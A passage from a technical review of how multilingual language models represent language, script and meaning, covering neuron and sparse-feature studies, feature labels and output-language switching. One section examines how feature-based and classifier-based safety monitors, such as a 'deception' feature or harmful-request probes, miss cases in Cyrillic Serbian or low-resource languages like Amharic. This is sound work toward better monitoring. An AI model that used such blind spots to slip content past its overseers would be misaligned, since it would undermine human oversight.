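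Larger models didn't share more in this study, and at some positions differences in syntax mattered slightly more in them. Lindsey and colleagues had found more sharing in the larger of two Claude models, but they counted features that respond to the same content, whereas this study tested a single grammatical direction. Its models also had at most 3.4 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens at the scale of current frontier models.

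## Separating a concept from its language and script

Spanish and Farsi differ in syntax, alphabet and share of the model's training text. Because their alphabets differ, the model receives the same meaning as entirely different tokens. When a feature fires on one language and not on another, any of these differences could be the reason, so researchers need to vary them one at a time to find out whether the feature stands for a concept.

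Researchers can change the script and little else by romanising a language, which means rewriting it in Latin letters, or by using a language that people already write in two alphabets, such as Serbian.

| Pair of texts | Script | Language | Tokens | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Russian | Different | Different | Different | English much larger |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | Same | Different | Partly different | Russian much larger |
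| Hindi and romanised Hindi | Different | Same | Different | Romanised much smaller |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Different | Same | Different | Latin probably larger |

No comparison between two scripts completely isolates the effect of script, because changing the letters also changes the tokens. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) describes a "script barrier", in which multilingual models struggle to share knowledge between languages with different scripts because the inputs don't match. The two main studies of how far this barrier extends into a model have seemingly opposite results.

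### Romanised Hindi and the units for Hindi

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, asked whether the units (neurons and dictionary features) that researchers associate with a language respond to the language itself or to its script. They used a program to romanise text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese. They identified each language's units with LAPE, the entropy measure described earlier, once for the original text and once for the romanised text, in Llama and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

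The sets of units for Hindi in its native script and in romanised form typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3. If the units responded to Hindi in any form, the two sets should be nearly the same. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, so the models weren't simply treating it as English. Even removing the accents from romanised text changed many of the units. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the overlap for dictionary features stayed low throughout.

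Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys most of the syntax but keeps the words and script, had much less effect. The overlap was around 0.6, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Verma and colleagues conclude that these units mainly track surface form, and that models process different scripts through separate internal spaces.

The results support the first conclusion better than the second, because of how the researchers selected the units. A dictionary feature had to fire on at least 98% of the sentences in some language. Almost no feature for a concept could meet this threshold; a dog feature, for example, would fail because few sentences mention dogs. The features that pass for Hindi fire on nearly every Hindi sentence, so it isn't surprising that many of them depend on the script. A strict cut-off also exaggerates small changes.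 A feature that fires on 99% of Hindi sentences in the original script and 97% of the romanised ones could be selected for the first set but not the second, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

The English results suggest another problem. Romanising English changes nothing because it is already in Latin letters, yet some neurons counted as English only when the other languages were in their own scripts. This is probably because LAPE compares languages with one another. It would count a neuron that responds to Latin letters as specific to English and Spanish only while the other languages were in other scripts. A neuron can therefore leave a language's set even if its response to that language stays the same. Some of the change in the Hindi set may have the same cause.

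### Do the models understand romanised text?

The overlap could also be low because the models had rarely seen romanised text and couldn't understand it. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

| Model | Hindi, original | Hindi, romanised | Russian, original | Russian, romanised | Japanese, original | Japanese, romanised |
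|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The researchers argue that a lack of training data can't explain the low overlap between the original and romanised units, because the larger models understand romanised text. This is convincing for Russian in the larger models, but it doesn't hold for Japanese, or for Hindi in Llama 3.2 1B, the model they analysed most closely. The overlap also rose along with the translation scores, from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, as one would expect if unfamiliarity with romanised text causes part of the separation.

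Romanising can change more than the script. Without tone marks, the Chinese words for "mother" (mā) and "horse" (mǎ) both become "ma". People who write Hindi in Latin letters also don't follow one set of rules. The dataset in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) lists an average of 1.8 spellings for each Hindi word, so a rule-based program can produce spellings that weren't in the model's training data. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of such conversions, concludes that they help most with low-resource languages closely related to better-resourced ones. Conversion can also introduce ambiguity and disrupt connections that a model has learned.

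Training a model on romanised text from the start removes the difference in familiarity. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) found that models trained this way did better on later tasks than models trained on ordinary spelling. Romanised text is therefore not inherently hard for models, so unfamiliarity is a more plausible reason for the poor translations.

### Which of these neurons affect the output?

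Verma and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations while the models processed English and Hindi. They replaced the activations of neurons from the romanisation test with the average values from the other language, and set those of neurons from the shuffling test to zero. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The table gives perplexity for Llama 3.2 1B relative to the unchanged model, so 1 means no effect.

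| Neurons changed | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in both the original and the romanised text | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Selected only in the original text | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Selected in both normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 2.79 |
| Selected only in normal text | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The model often switched to fluent English, which has a lower perplexity, so the 0.31 doesn't mean that its Hindi improved. When the researchers zeroed the neurons that shuffling hadn't affected, the model sometimes mixed Latin and Devanagari letters within a single Hindi word.

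In the main text, Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on units that stay the same when the script or word order changes. Their table supports this for word order but shows the opposite for script, because the neurons selected in both scripts had little effect. In an appendix, they instead conclude that neurons tied to a script matter most. This fits both results, because shuffling the words leaves the script unchanged, so neurons still selected after shuffling can be tied to the script.

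The pattern varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, changing the neurons shared by the two scripts more than doubled the perplexity of Hindi. In Llama 3 8B, changing the neurons selected only in the original Hindi script multiplied perplexity by almost eight, whereas the same change had lowered it in the smaller model. Many of these neurons evidently help a model write in the right language and script. But the experiments can't show where a model represents meaning, because the selection had already excluded almost every concept-specific unit.

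### One language in two alphabets

Serbian allows a cleaner test because a researcher can change the script and keep every word. *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023) describes it as the only European language whose speakers use two official alphabets. Fixed rules convert text between Cyrillic and Latin script without loss.

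*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to separate the effects of script, language, wording and meaning. Its 300 sentences came from a collection of professional translations, about equally from news, children's educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Cyrillic Serbian and Latin-script Serbian. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers per language checked them. They corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian, usually by changing only a few words.

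Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at the last token, using a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across layers. The last column shows how many features two texts would share at each overlap if each activated about 22 features, as a text did in one middle layer.

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
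|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Everything, including meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. This overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which is good evidence that many of the features respond to meaning. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high through most of the model and drops sharply near the output, while the overlap between Serbian and Russian declines throughout the second half of the model.

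The rows aren't fully comparable, since Karne tested script on Serbian and wording on English. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so the overlap would probably be lower between Serbian and a more distant language such as Chinese. A Serbian word also takes more tokens in Cyrillic (2.26 on average) than in Latin script (1.98), though the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

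The overlap also depends on the model and the dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from Llama Scope, the overlap between the two scripts was only 0.48, although changing the script still had the smallest effect of any change.

Model size probably also matters. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study with 30 sentences, Karne found that the overlap between the two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest. The overlap between a Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the same script was about 0.6 in the smallest model and about 0.5 in the largest. Karne's conclusion that changing the script has less effect than paraphrasing is therefore true of the largest model but not the smallest.

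### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Verma and colleagues found that changing the script replaces most of a language's units, while Karne found that it leaves most features active. Both results can be true of the same model, because Verma and colleagues counted only units associated with a language, whereas Karne counted every active feature. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 22 features, 3 for the script and 19 for the content, and changing the script replaces only the 3 script features. The two versions then share 19 of 25 distinct features, an overlap of 0.76, but the overlap among script features alone is zero.

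Karne's other explanation is that training data rarely includes romanised Hindi but often includes Serbian in both scripts. Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of the pages that Common Crawl collects from the web, compared with 6.1% for Russian. Karne cites an estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. Marovac and colleagues describe the differences between Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin as small, and *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of training text, contains about 21 million Bosnian documents in Latin script. By training on these related languages, a model may learn Latin-script Serbian much better than the Serbian figures alone suggest.

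Two other differences, in model size and in which tokens were measured, would tend to make Karne's overlap higher. Karne's main model has 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest model Verma and colleagues tested. Karne also looked only at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In most of these texts that token is probably a full stop, which is the same in both alphabets. Verma and colleagues used every token, including fragments that the model was still combining into words.

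Researchers could test how much each explanation matters by swapping the methods. They could count all the active features for Hindi and romanised Hindi in Gemma 3 27B. An overlap near 0.7 would mean that the choice of units accounts for most of the disagreement, while an overlap near 0.3 would suggest that unfamiliar text is the cause.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that script is a fairly small part of what a model represents. They compared Hindi and Arabic sentences with romanised versions in Llama and Aya models, and found that the models' representations of the two scripts became clearly separate mainly in the late layers. Adding a single direction at each layer could switch the script of the output while largely preserving its meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the output of five attention heads throughout generation turned romanised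 Hindi into Devanagari on every test prompt. Such a small change shouldn't be enough if the model handled each script through entirely separate features.

In the early layers, a simple classifier could barely tell the two scripts apart. This is puzzling because the scripts share almost no tokens, so the vocabulary vectors alone should make them easy to distinguish. The measurements for those layers may therefore be unreliable.

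Gurgurov and colleagues also argue that Latin script has a special role. When models converted Malayalam words into scripts such as Devanagari or Greek, the logit lens often returned fragments of the word in Latin letters before the final answer. However, Latin tokens may only be the closest match to a representation that belongs to no script, and the same objection applies to the evidence from English words that the lens returns from the middle layers.

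### Testing feature labels in Serbian

Feature descriptions usually come from a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 reads the 40 examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A model then scores the description by using it to predict whether the feature fires on 100 other examples. If all the examples are in English, a good score shows only that the description predicts when the feature fires on English text.

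Karne tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, at four layers of Gemma 3 27B. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose label described content, such as "Olympic athletes", as opposed to form, such as "Cyrillic characters". A feature that really tracks its content should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. For each version *c* of the sentences, the miss rate is

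$$\text{MR}(c) = \frac{\text{feature–sentence pairs in which the feature is silent on version } c}{\text{all feature–sentence pairs tested}}$$

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

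At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases but an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions. They missed the Cyrillic versions 1.35 times as often as the Latin-script ones, although the words were identical. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features missed only the Latin-script Serbian version.

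The difference between the scripts appeared in every topic category and grew with depth. Labels from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave almost the same ratios. In Gemma 3 1B, the gap between languages was much larger. At the last layer tested, its features missed 5.9% of the English paraphrases and 53.8% of the Serbian versions.

Karne suggests that features are less reliable for text that is rarer in training, and the order of the miss rates fits this. But the rarest form, Cyrillic Serbian, also takes the most tokens per word, so the test can't separate the effect of rarity from that of tokenization.

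The fourfold difference is probably an overestimate. Karne chose features that had fired on one English and one Russian version of each sentence, which favours those two languages. It would be fairer to also choose features that fire on English and Serbian, and measure how often they fail to fire on Russian. The ratio between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable because Karne used neither script to choose features.

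Some of the misses also occurred on sentences that didn't contain the labelled concept. Karne inspected 60 misses and found that the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. The label was too narrow to describe what had activated the feature, so its failure to fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version doesn't show whether it detects emergency preparedness in Serbian.

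If the 58% applies at layer 53, about 17 of the 30 percentage points are cases in which the concept was present but the feature did not fire. The rest are still a problem for anyone relying on the labels, because there too the label failed to predict when the feature would fire.

### Monitoring a model through labelled features

Suppose a company monitors a model by watching a feature labelled "deception". If this feature were typical of those at layer 53, it would miss roughly one in three Cyrillic Serbian texts about deception, and the company couldn't tell this from the label. Testing only in English wouldn't reveal the problem either, since features in that layer were most reliable on English paraphrases.

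Real monitors might do better. Karne's sentences came from news, textbooks and travel guides, so the study doesn't measure how well features detect deception. It also checked only the last token. The "Olympic athletes" feature might have fired on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and stopped before the end of the sentence, and then a monitor that checks every token would have detected it.

A feature that seems inactive may also just be weaker than usual. In one middle layer, the median active feature was 1.67 times as strong as its JumpReLU threshold, so a 40% drop in strength would reduce its output to zero. A monitor could use the score before the threshold is applied, or a lower threshold for languages in which the feature tends to be weak.

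Karne also objects that a more general feature may fire when a specific one doesn't. If the "Olympic athletes" feature doesn't fire but a feature for sport does, the model still represents part of what the sentence is about. The missed features would then show a loss of detail, perhaps because the model is less certain about rarer text, rather than a failure to understand it. Karne didn't check which features fired instead, so this remains possible.

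But it wouldn't help much with monitoring. For example, an active feature for conversation in general doesn't help detect deception. The company could monitor the general feature as well, but would then get many more false alarms.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) suggests that this kind of loss does occur, even in classifiers trained on whole activation vectors. Such classifiers can use every feature at once, so they don't fail just because one is inactive. Balani and Panda trained classifiers on English prompts to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on translations into nine other languages. The harmless prompts in the easy test were ordinary instructions, while those in the hard test were chosen to resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The scores below, for Qwen2.5 7B, are the probability that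 a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A general feature for danger or violence would be enough for the easy test, but the hard test requires finer distinctions. These results are consistent with the general features working in Amharic and the specific ones not working, although Balani and Panda didn't examine individual features. Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for many languages, had similar scores.

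The choice of layer may also account for some of the drop. In Qwen, the classifier for the easy test used layer 13 and the one for the hard test used layer 23, because those layers gave the best results in English, and Karne found that features were less consistent across languages in later layers. Balani and Panda could check this by running both tests at the same layer. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations had similar measured quality, yet Vietnamese scored 0.981 on the hard test. How finely the tokenizer splits words may also contribute, but with only nine languages, the study can't separate that effect from the effect of scarce training data.

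Researchers disagree about how well models represent harmfulness in low-resource languages. According to Balani and Panda, earlier work by Aziz and colleagues found that models' refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9% in these languages, although a classifier could still recognise harmful requests almost as well as in English. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still represented harmfulness and mainly needed a different decision threshold. Resetting the threshold with a few examples in each language recovered many of the lost refusals. Balani and Panda reply that those results came from easy comparisons, which can't distinguish a strong representation from a weak one. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports that harmful prompts in such languages connect only weakly with a model's English safety representations, though its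 evidence is correlational.

Monitoring teams can test for this by running their features or classifiers on translated examples in every script that people use, including harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Labelling features from examples in several languages would also help, and it needn't cost much. The method that used GPT-4.1 drew on 15 languages and cost about $50 for 540 features, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $1,500. If a monitor is weaker in one language but still separates harmful texts from harmless ones, a new threshold may be enough. No threshold would separate them in Amharic, where the score on the hard test was close to chance.

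## How a model settles its output language

A model can understand a question in Arabic, work out the right answer and then write it in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) named this error "language confusion" and found severe cases in Llama and Mistral models. The error can affect a whole response, one line or a single word.

Such errors show that the language a model reads, the language it will write and the content it will express can vary independently. In most text they vary together, so a feature active on French text could be involved in any of the three.

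### Neurons tied to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used LAPE, the entropy measure described earlier, to look for neurons associated with each language. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through Llama 2 and other models. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to be active on more than about half the tokens in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gave about 23,000 neurons. English had 836, while the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each.

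About 7,000 of these neurons were in the second layer, and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, which fits the idea of a shared middle stage.

The researchers then set one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Indonesian answers |
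|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.16 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.56 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.34 |

Performance in each language dropped most when the model lost that language's own neurons, but losing the Spanish neurons reduced performance in French almost as much as losing the French ones. Without its neurons for simplified Chinese, the model mixed traditional characters with English. This fits Verma and colleagues' finding that many such units respond to script.

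Raising the neurons to their average value for a language had the opposite effect. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, with little change in quality. The neurons clearly affect the output language, but these experiments changed early and late neurons together, so they can't separate the neurons' effect on reading from their effect on writing. Zeroing only the neurons in the last few layers would be a better test of writing.

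### Dictionary features tied to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar search on dictionary features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They scored feature *s* for language *L* by

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

where μ is the feature's mean activation on text in one language and *K* is the number of languages. This score rewards strength as well as specificity. A feature with a mean of 100 on French and 60 on every other language scores 40, ahead of one with 30 on French and 0 elsewhere.

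For most languages, one feature stood out. Removing the directions of a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but only slightly worse in others. French and Spanish overlapped here too, since the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Deng and colleagues also separated a word's language from the language of its context by ending Spanish sentences with a French or Korean noun. The Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the French or Korean feature was less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers. Language features in these layers therefore partly reflect the language of the preceding text, which is usually also the language the model should write next.

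*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses a stricter selection based on LAPE. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of texts in one language, and its activation probability in every other language had to be below half its highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed, mostly in the middle to late layers. Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting that language, and affected other languages less than suppressing neurons did. Intervening on English features, however, had little effect.

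Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead here too. One Korean feature's label refers to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but the feature had to fire on nearly every Korean text to be selected.

The features are good at identifying a language. A classifier can count how often each language's features are active and pick the language with the highest count. On 15 languages, this was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard language classifier. The same method did poorly with neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, but neurons and features were about equally good in Gemma 2. Counting favours languages that have more features.

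A feature can identify the language a model is reading without affecting the language it writes. Adding such features to a model with no prompt did move its output towards the chosen language, but adding them more strongly made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes language steering with sparse features as brittle, with success varying unpredictably between models and layers.

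Deng and colleagues had more success by using the features indirectly. At each token, they checked whether features for the original language were active. If so, they added an ordinary steering vector, the difference between average activations in two languages. In 21 of 27 comparisons, steering three layers at once with this check made the model continue in the chosen language more often than steering one layer without it. But the features only determined when to steer, and the steering vector came from whole activations, so this isn't evidence that the features themselves can change the output language.

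### No help with transfer between languages

If these neurons held a model's ability in a language, activating them might help the model apply what it learned in English when working in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models on English examples of a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the models in other languages while setting the neurons for the test language to fixed values.

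With LAPE neurons in Llama, the best setting raised accuracy on that task from 75.0 to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4% in Urdu, but every setting lowered it in Vietnamese. Training only the language neurons worked no better than training random ones. In question answering, setting the Chinese neurons to their average value cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56 to 10%. When a second method selected the neurons, largely different ones, the share rose from 56 to 61%, but such gains weren't consistent.

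Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information needed for the task, and that fixing their values destroys it. The large drops in question answering support this. The sentence task is a weak test of writing because the model only has to choose a label, but the result is still evidence that controlling the output language better doesn't by itself improve a model's skills in that language.

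### The token where the language switches

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, replaced the first wrong-language token in Llama 3 8B's answers with the token chosen by a version of the model tuned on many languages. The average share of lines in the right language rose from 40% to 73%, which shows that one token can settle the language of much of the text that follows.

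They then read the layers just before that token with the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. English tokens led in the early and middle layers. Tokens of the right language overtook them in the last few layers when the next token was correct, but not when the model was about to switch to English. Nie and colleagues conclude that failures in the last layers cause the confusion. The lens can't establish this, because the last layer determines the output, so English must lead there whenever the model is about to write English, whatever the cause.

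Their intervention is better evidence. They measured how much each neuron raised the probability of the wrong token, then found the 100 neurons whose influence fell most after multilingual tuning. Setting those neurons to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 36 to 78%, averaged over 14 languages other than English. The edited model came within five percentage points of the tuned one in only three of the 14 languages, and Korean reached 40%, so the researchers overstate the result when they consider it as good as multilingual tuning for most languages.

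Sparse features can also affect unexpected language switches. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined unexpected switches to Chinese in five models. The score of a Chinese feature rose over several tokens before the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at the final layer, just before the first Chinese token, made switches less common, while subtracting the direction of an unrelated language had almost no effect.

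### Keeping the content fixed while the language changes

To test whether a model settles its output language before or after the content, researchers need to vary one without the other. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this with sentences available in many languages. They had Gemma 3 4B translate the same sentence in two directions, one it handles well and one it handles badly. For example, the good run might go from Hindi to English and the bad run from Kashmiri to Chinese. They used 22 such pairs of directions.

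They then replaced the model's state in the bad run, one layer at a time and only at the last token of the prompt, the colon after the name of the target language. They did this while the model generated its first output token, then let it continue without intervention. The new state came from one of four sources.

| Donor | Whose content it carries | Language signal from the good run |
|---|---|---|
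| Matched: the good run on the same sentence | The same sentence's | Yes |
| Shuffled: the good run on a different sentence | Another sentence's | Yes |
| Mean: the average of all good runs | No particular sentence's | Yes |
| Mean difference: the average good run minus the average bad run, added to the existing state | None added, and the existing content stays | Yes |

An effect must come from the sentence's content if only the matched donor produces it, but can't if all four donors do.

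In six pairs, the good run produced English and the bad run produced another language. The researchers scored the output against an English reference translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in letters and words. Before layer 15, no donor raised the score by 2 points or more. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain jumped from 6–8 points to 28–32 for all four donors, with almost no difference between matched and shuffled donors. Between 68% and 94% of outputs were in English. The state at layer 16 therefore supplied the same signal for English regardless of the sentence.

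Content became available at layer 17. Seven of the pairs shared a target language, so the donor could change only the content. At layer 17, the matched donor improved translations by 1.8 points and the shuffled one worsened them by 2.4 points.

A four-choice reading-comprehension test gave a clearer result. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it levelled off at 0.26, about what guessing would give.

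When the good run's target wasn't English, most switches began only at layers 22 to 24, and fewer outputs changed. At most 44% switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

Qwen and Llama gave the same order at different depths:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
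| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English layer | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a small but significant advantage at layer 13. These layer numbers also apply only to the last token of the prompt. The model may have computed the content in earlier layers at other tokens and moved it to the last token at layer 17.

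### Is English really the default?

Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at layer 16 as an English default, but their patching results alone don't establish this. A default should also be present in a run that is about to write Chinese, and anything equally present in the good and bad runs cancels out in the mean difference between them. The mean difference still switched the output to English, so the effective signal must be something that the good runs have and the bad runs lack, presumably because the good runs' prompts asked for English. A more cautious interpretation is that the model can commit to English at layer 16 and to most other languages only later.

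The early group may not be limited to English either. Qian and Scherrer describe it as high-resource languages in Latin script, which would cover the one pair whose good run produced German.

The logit lens provides better evidence that Gemma defaults to English. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the output. The English source sentence may have caused this rise, so a translation from Chinese into Nynorsk would be a fairer test.

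Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, also found a pull towards English. Srivastav found a single direction at each layer that separates two languages and added it at different strengths. Steering towards English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair. In Qwen3.5 9B, steering towards English succeeded in 83% of outputs, compared with 7% for steering from English to Chinese.

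That gap is probably overstated, because the measure for Chinese counts Chinese characters. French, or any other text without them, would pass as English. For English and Spanish, Srivastav used a language classifier and still found a gap, with 45% towards English and 23% away from it in Qwen3.5 2B. Steering between Chinese and Spanish had no such consistent imbalance, though the character count has the same weakness there.

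In one case, removing the language direction also moved the output mostly into English. Doing this at the last layer of Qwen3.5 2B cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) reports a similar preference for English, which gets more probability than Hindi, Spanish, French or German in the first three tokens a model writes. It describes this as a prior rather than a limit on ability, but a model that writes Hindi badly could show the same preference.

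### A language signal that sparse features miss

Qian and Scherrer then tested whether sparse features carry these signals, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 262,000 features per layer. They measured how much of the mean difference **r** the 50 top-ranked features can reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta} \lVert r - X\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The columns of *X* are the features' decoder directions, and β holds the best-fitting weights. A value of 1 means the features reproduce **r** exactly.

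| | English or another language | Two closely related languages |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15–16 | 24–25 |
| *R*² with 50 features | 0.48–0.54 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Outputs switched by donors made from whole states | 76–97% | 6–7% |
| Outputs in the new language after changing sparse features | 0–5%, as with no change | No more than with whole states |

They checked by hand what each feature responded to, then removed features for the bad run's language and added features for the good run's. This intervention never produced the switch to English, even at four times the normal strength, but adding the mean difference, a single direction, did. The dictionary must represent part of that direction poorly, because *R*² was 0.80 at layer 13 and 0.76 at layer 17 but dipped at the layers where the switch happens.

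The failure doesn't rule out every combination of features. At layer 16, the best combination of 50 features has a cosine of about 0.73 (√0.54) with the full direction. Adding that combination, scaled to the same length, would show whether the effective part of the direction lies inside or outside the combination.

The result for related languages needs a different explanation. The features reproduce the distinction almost completely, but even intervening on the whole state hardly changed the output, so features could not have done much better. The researchers intervened only on the first output token, which may have been too weak a cue. An English "The" leads the model to continue in English, much as the single replaced tokens did in Llama 3. But Norwegian and Swedish sentences can both begin with "Det", and the model can then use the word "Norwegian" in the prompt again and continue in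 Norwegian. Intervening at every token would test this. In *Qwen-Scope*, switches to Chinese became rarer when researchers changed a feature at the point where the language was about to change.

Sparse features did affect content. When Qian and Scherrer subtracted the features specific to each sentence from the matched donor, the English output improved by 4.6 points at layer 16 but worsened by 3.6 points at layer 17 and 18.5 at layer 28. Removing the same amount of random features was much worse at every layer. The Gemma dictionary can therefore capture information that the model uses, even though it failed on the English signal.

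All such tests depend on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the state. Qian and Scherrer measure this as one minus the ratio of the error's length to the state's length. The score was 0.90 to 0.96 in Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama. Sparse features also failed to switch Qwen to English, but this is weak evidence because so much of the state is missing. Qian and Scherrer couldn't run the test in Llama because they found no features exclusive to one language.

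Even Gemma's small error could matter, because if the English direction is a tenth as long as the whole state, an error of 5% could hide half of that direction. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes dictionaries trained on many languages, which might represent the direction better.

### An English default and a shared space

A shared space can form without English, but a model trained mostly on English could still be biased toward writing English once it has represented the content in a shared form. The signal in Gemma looks more like this bias than a translation, because an English translation would differ from sentence to sentence, yet the average over many sentences worked as well as the matched state.

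*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a mechanism that would allow both. It identifies two types of neurons that move hidden states between language-specific spaces and a shared one. Only one type consists mostly of language-specific neurons. The small number of English neurons in Llama 2 also fits Harrasse and colleagues' suggestion that a model writes in English unless something pushes it toward another language. But the number may instead be small because neurons for English also fire on English words in other languages' texts and so fail the entropy test.

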